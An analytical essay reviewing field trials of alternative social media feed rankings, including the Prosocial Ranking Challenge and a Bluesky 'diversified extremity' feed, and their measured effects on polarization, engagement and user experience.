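In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the first trial to directly compare several alternative ranking algorithms on multiple platforms. They invited researchers to submit algorithms that might reduce hostility between political groups or improve what people know, and a panel of experts judged the entries. They then tested three entries and two algorithms they had chosen themselves.

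A browser extension applied the five algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. It took the top 30 to 50 items that each platform was about to show, sent them to a server, and reordered, removed or added posts. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. Of the 9,386 people in the final sample, 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking and the rest each got one of the five.

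| Algorithm | What it did | What judged the posts | Polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Google's Perspective classifiers | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, outrage and similar content | The same classifiers | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | The language model GPT-4o | Not significant |
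| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | A language model | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news organisations on topics the user followed | Expert ratings of the organisations | −0.044 |

With all five algorithms combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change that would move a typical person past about one in a hundred others. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run increase of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, and conclude that the algorithms reversed around two and a half years of that increase.

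The Prosocial Ranking Challenge researchers also call their result similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. The Challenge measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two sides, which narrowed partly because people felt cooler about their own. Whether that is an improvement depends on why they cooled. Participants' trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which suggests that they hadn't simply become more cynical.

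With the changed rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The combined effect was a loss of about 15 seconds a day. The increase on X implies that its existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there. The researchers don't know why X differed. Only Diverse Approval, the algorithm whose approach was closest to bridging-based ranking, reduced time on X.

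Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. This side effect is about as large as the benefit, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger. It came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Political news can be depressing, and both algorithms added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team also had no real chance to test the algorithms on users and refine them beforehand, as a platform would.

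Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best of the five, because it reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experience. But the trial was too small to show that it is better than the others.

Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence showed no significant change. Knowledge of the news didn't change significantly either, even among people whose feeds were up to 15 per cent news under Add News. People who see a headline while scrolling may not read the story, and those who follow an election closely may already know what the added posts contain.

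The researchers found significant effects on only three of the ten main outcomes they had planned in advance, and the effect on polarization was barely significant. The last survey drew only 3,739 responses, although the researchers found no sign that people given a new algorithm were more likely to drop out. The estimates for all five algorithms point in the same direction, which supports the result, and the six-month trial was long enough for most of the novelty to wear off.

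The effect on polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was so small that the 2020 trial of like-minded sources would probably have missed it. The trials also tested different kinds of changes, and showing people fewer posts from their own side does not necessarily make the posts they see kinder. The 2020 trials therefore don't show that ranking has no effect on polarization, and the later trials don't contradict them.

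### A feed with quieter extremists

The browser extensions had to work with what a platform had already selected. Bluesky lets outsiders build the whole feed, so researchers could compare their own engagement-based algorithm with two alternatives. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the trial, which *Nature* published in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American users got an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of accounts that post often and tend to be extreme.

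The engagement-based feed showed roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its users came to think people in their network were more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts, which the researchers hadn't expected. William Brady, who led the study, suggested in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that people see toxic posts surrounded by objections and conclude that everyone disapproves.

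The alternative feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. These results were better than those of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, perhaps partly because the Bluesky researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves, with far less data than X or Facebook uses to predict what people like. That feed was probably easier to improve on than a large company's algorithm.

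It also isn't entirely clear what the alternative feed did. Kellogg Insight reports that it only reduced the prominence of the most extreme accounts and made no decisions about content. Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If it did, toxicity was bound to fall. The result is more interesting if Kellogg Insight's description is right, because it means a platform can make its feed calmer by giving weight to more of its users, without anyone judging individual posts.

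People on the engagement-based feed didn't post, like or share differently from the others. This suggests that what people see changes more quickly than their behavior. Bluesky's users lean left and the trial lasted only two months, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

### What happens to the people who post

In all of these trials, researchers changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so someone who writes posts for a large audience would not have noticed. Suppose a politician can post an angry message that reaches 100,000 people or a calm one that reaches 60,000. If a new ranking halves the reach of angry posts for everyone, the angry message reaches only 50,000, and the politician has a reason to write the calm one. If the new ranking applies to one user in a thousand, the angry message still reaches 99,950 people, and the politician still has a reason to post it.

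The trials therefore measure what happens when people see a different selection of the same posts, but not what happens when the posts themselves change. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the 2020 trial of chronological feeds. Clementson argues that this limitation explains how mixed results about persuasion can be compatible with serious harm, since a ranking can lead thousands of people to write worse posts even if it doesn't change a reader's beliefs.

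Stray and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who became less polarized shared less polarizing material, so their friends would benefit too. The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. For all these reasons, the researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopts one of their algorithms.

They may be right about polarization, but creators can also make a good ranking worse, and a small trial misses this harm for the same reason it misses the benefits. Nobody in a trial has a reason to deceive the classifier. Once a politician's audience depends on a score for compassion or curiosity, staff will learn which phrases raise the score, and a well-phrased insult may rank above a blunt but honest complaint. News organisations might add a sentence of false balance to every story. Facebook's 2018 change also looked attractive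 until people who wanted attention adapted to it.

Changing the ranking for whole communities would be more informative. A platform could choose 20 of 40 similar cities or language groups at random, change everyone's feed there for a year, and compare what local politicians, newspapers and ordinary users post in the two groups. Some posts would cross the boundaries, so the method works best for communities that mostly talk among themselves. Only the platforms can run this experiment on the largest networks. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. It will show whether people want such feeds, but those who sign up won't be typical, and creators will adapt only if the audience becomes large.

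### Whether anyone has tested deliberated judgments

Most of these trials provide little evidence about ranking by collective human judgment, because they didn't use it. Facebook's 2018 change ranked posts by engagement, and the chronological feeds ranked them by time of posting. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model, as did two of the five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Two others used Google's classifiers, which were trained on people's labels for short pieces of text, and the fifth used expert ratings of news organisations. No participants in these trials, and no panel acting for them, discussed which posts deserved a large audience.

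Diverse Approval used a language model's guesses about what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging, rather than ratings from actual party members. Its disappointing result could mean that cross-party approval is a poor objective, that the model guessed badly, or that the trial was too small to detect a benefit. Asking real Republicans and Democrats to rate a sample of the posts would at least show whether the model guessed badly.

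There appears to be no published field trial that ranked people's feeds by a group's deliberated judgments and then measured the effects on those people. The closest attempts did only part of this. The survey experiments at Meta and Kuaishou used people's quick answers about their own experience. The Twitter audit used each user's own preferences and lasted one sitting. YouTube uses trained evaluators and has reported a drop in viewing of borderline videos, but not what viewers learned or whether they were better off. Community Notes relies on people who disagree with each other, but they judge notes rather than the feed. Tournesol has collected group judgments and has a browser extension that displays its recommendations, but it hasn't run such a trial.

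The cost of human judgments is a smaller obstacle here than it is for ranking a whole feed. Add News inserted posts from a short list of sources and had the largest estimated effect of the five algorithms. A citizens' panel could choose such a list, or a few hundred videos that explain subjects in the news, over a few weekends. Researchers could then show one group the panel's choices, a second group a language model's choices from the same pool, and a third group the posts with the highest predicted engagement. All three groups would see the same number of added posts, so any difference between them would come from how the posts were chosen.
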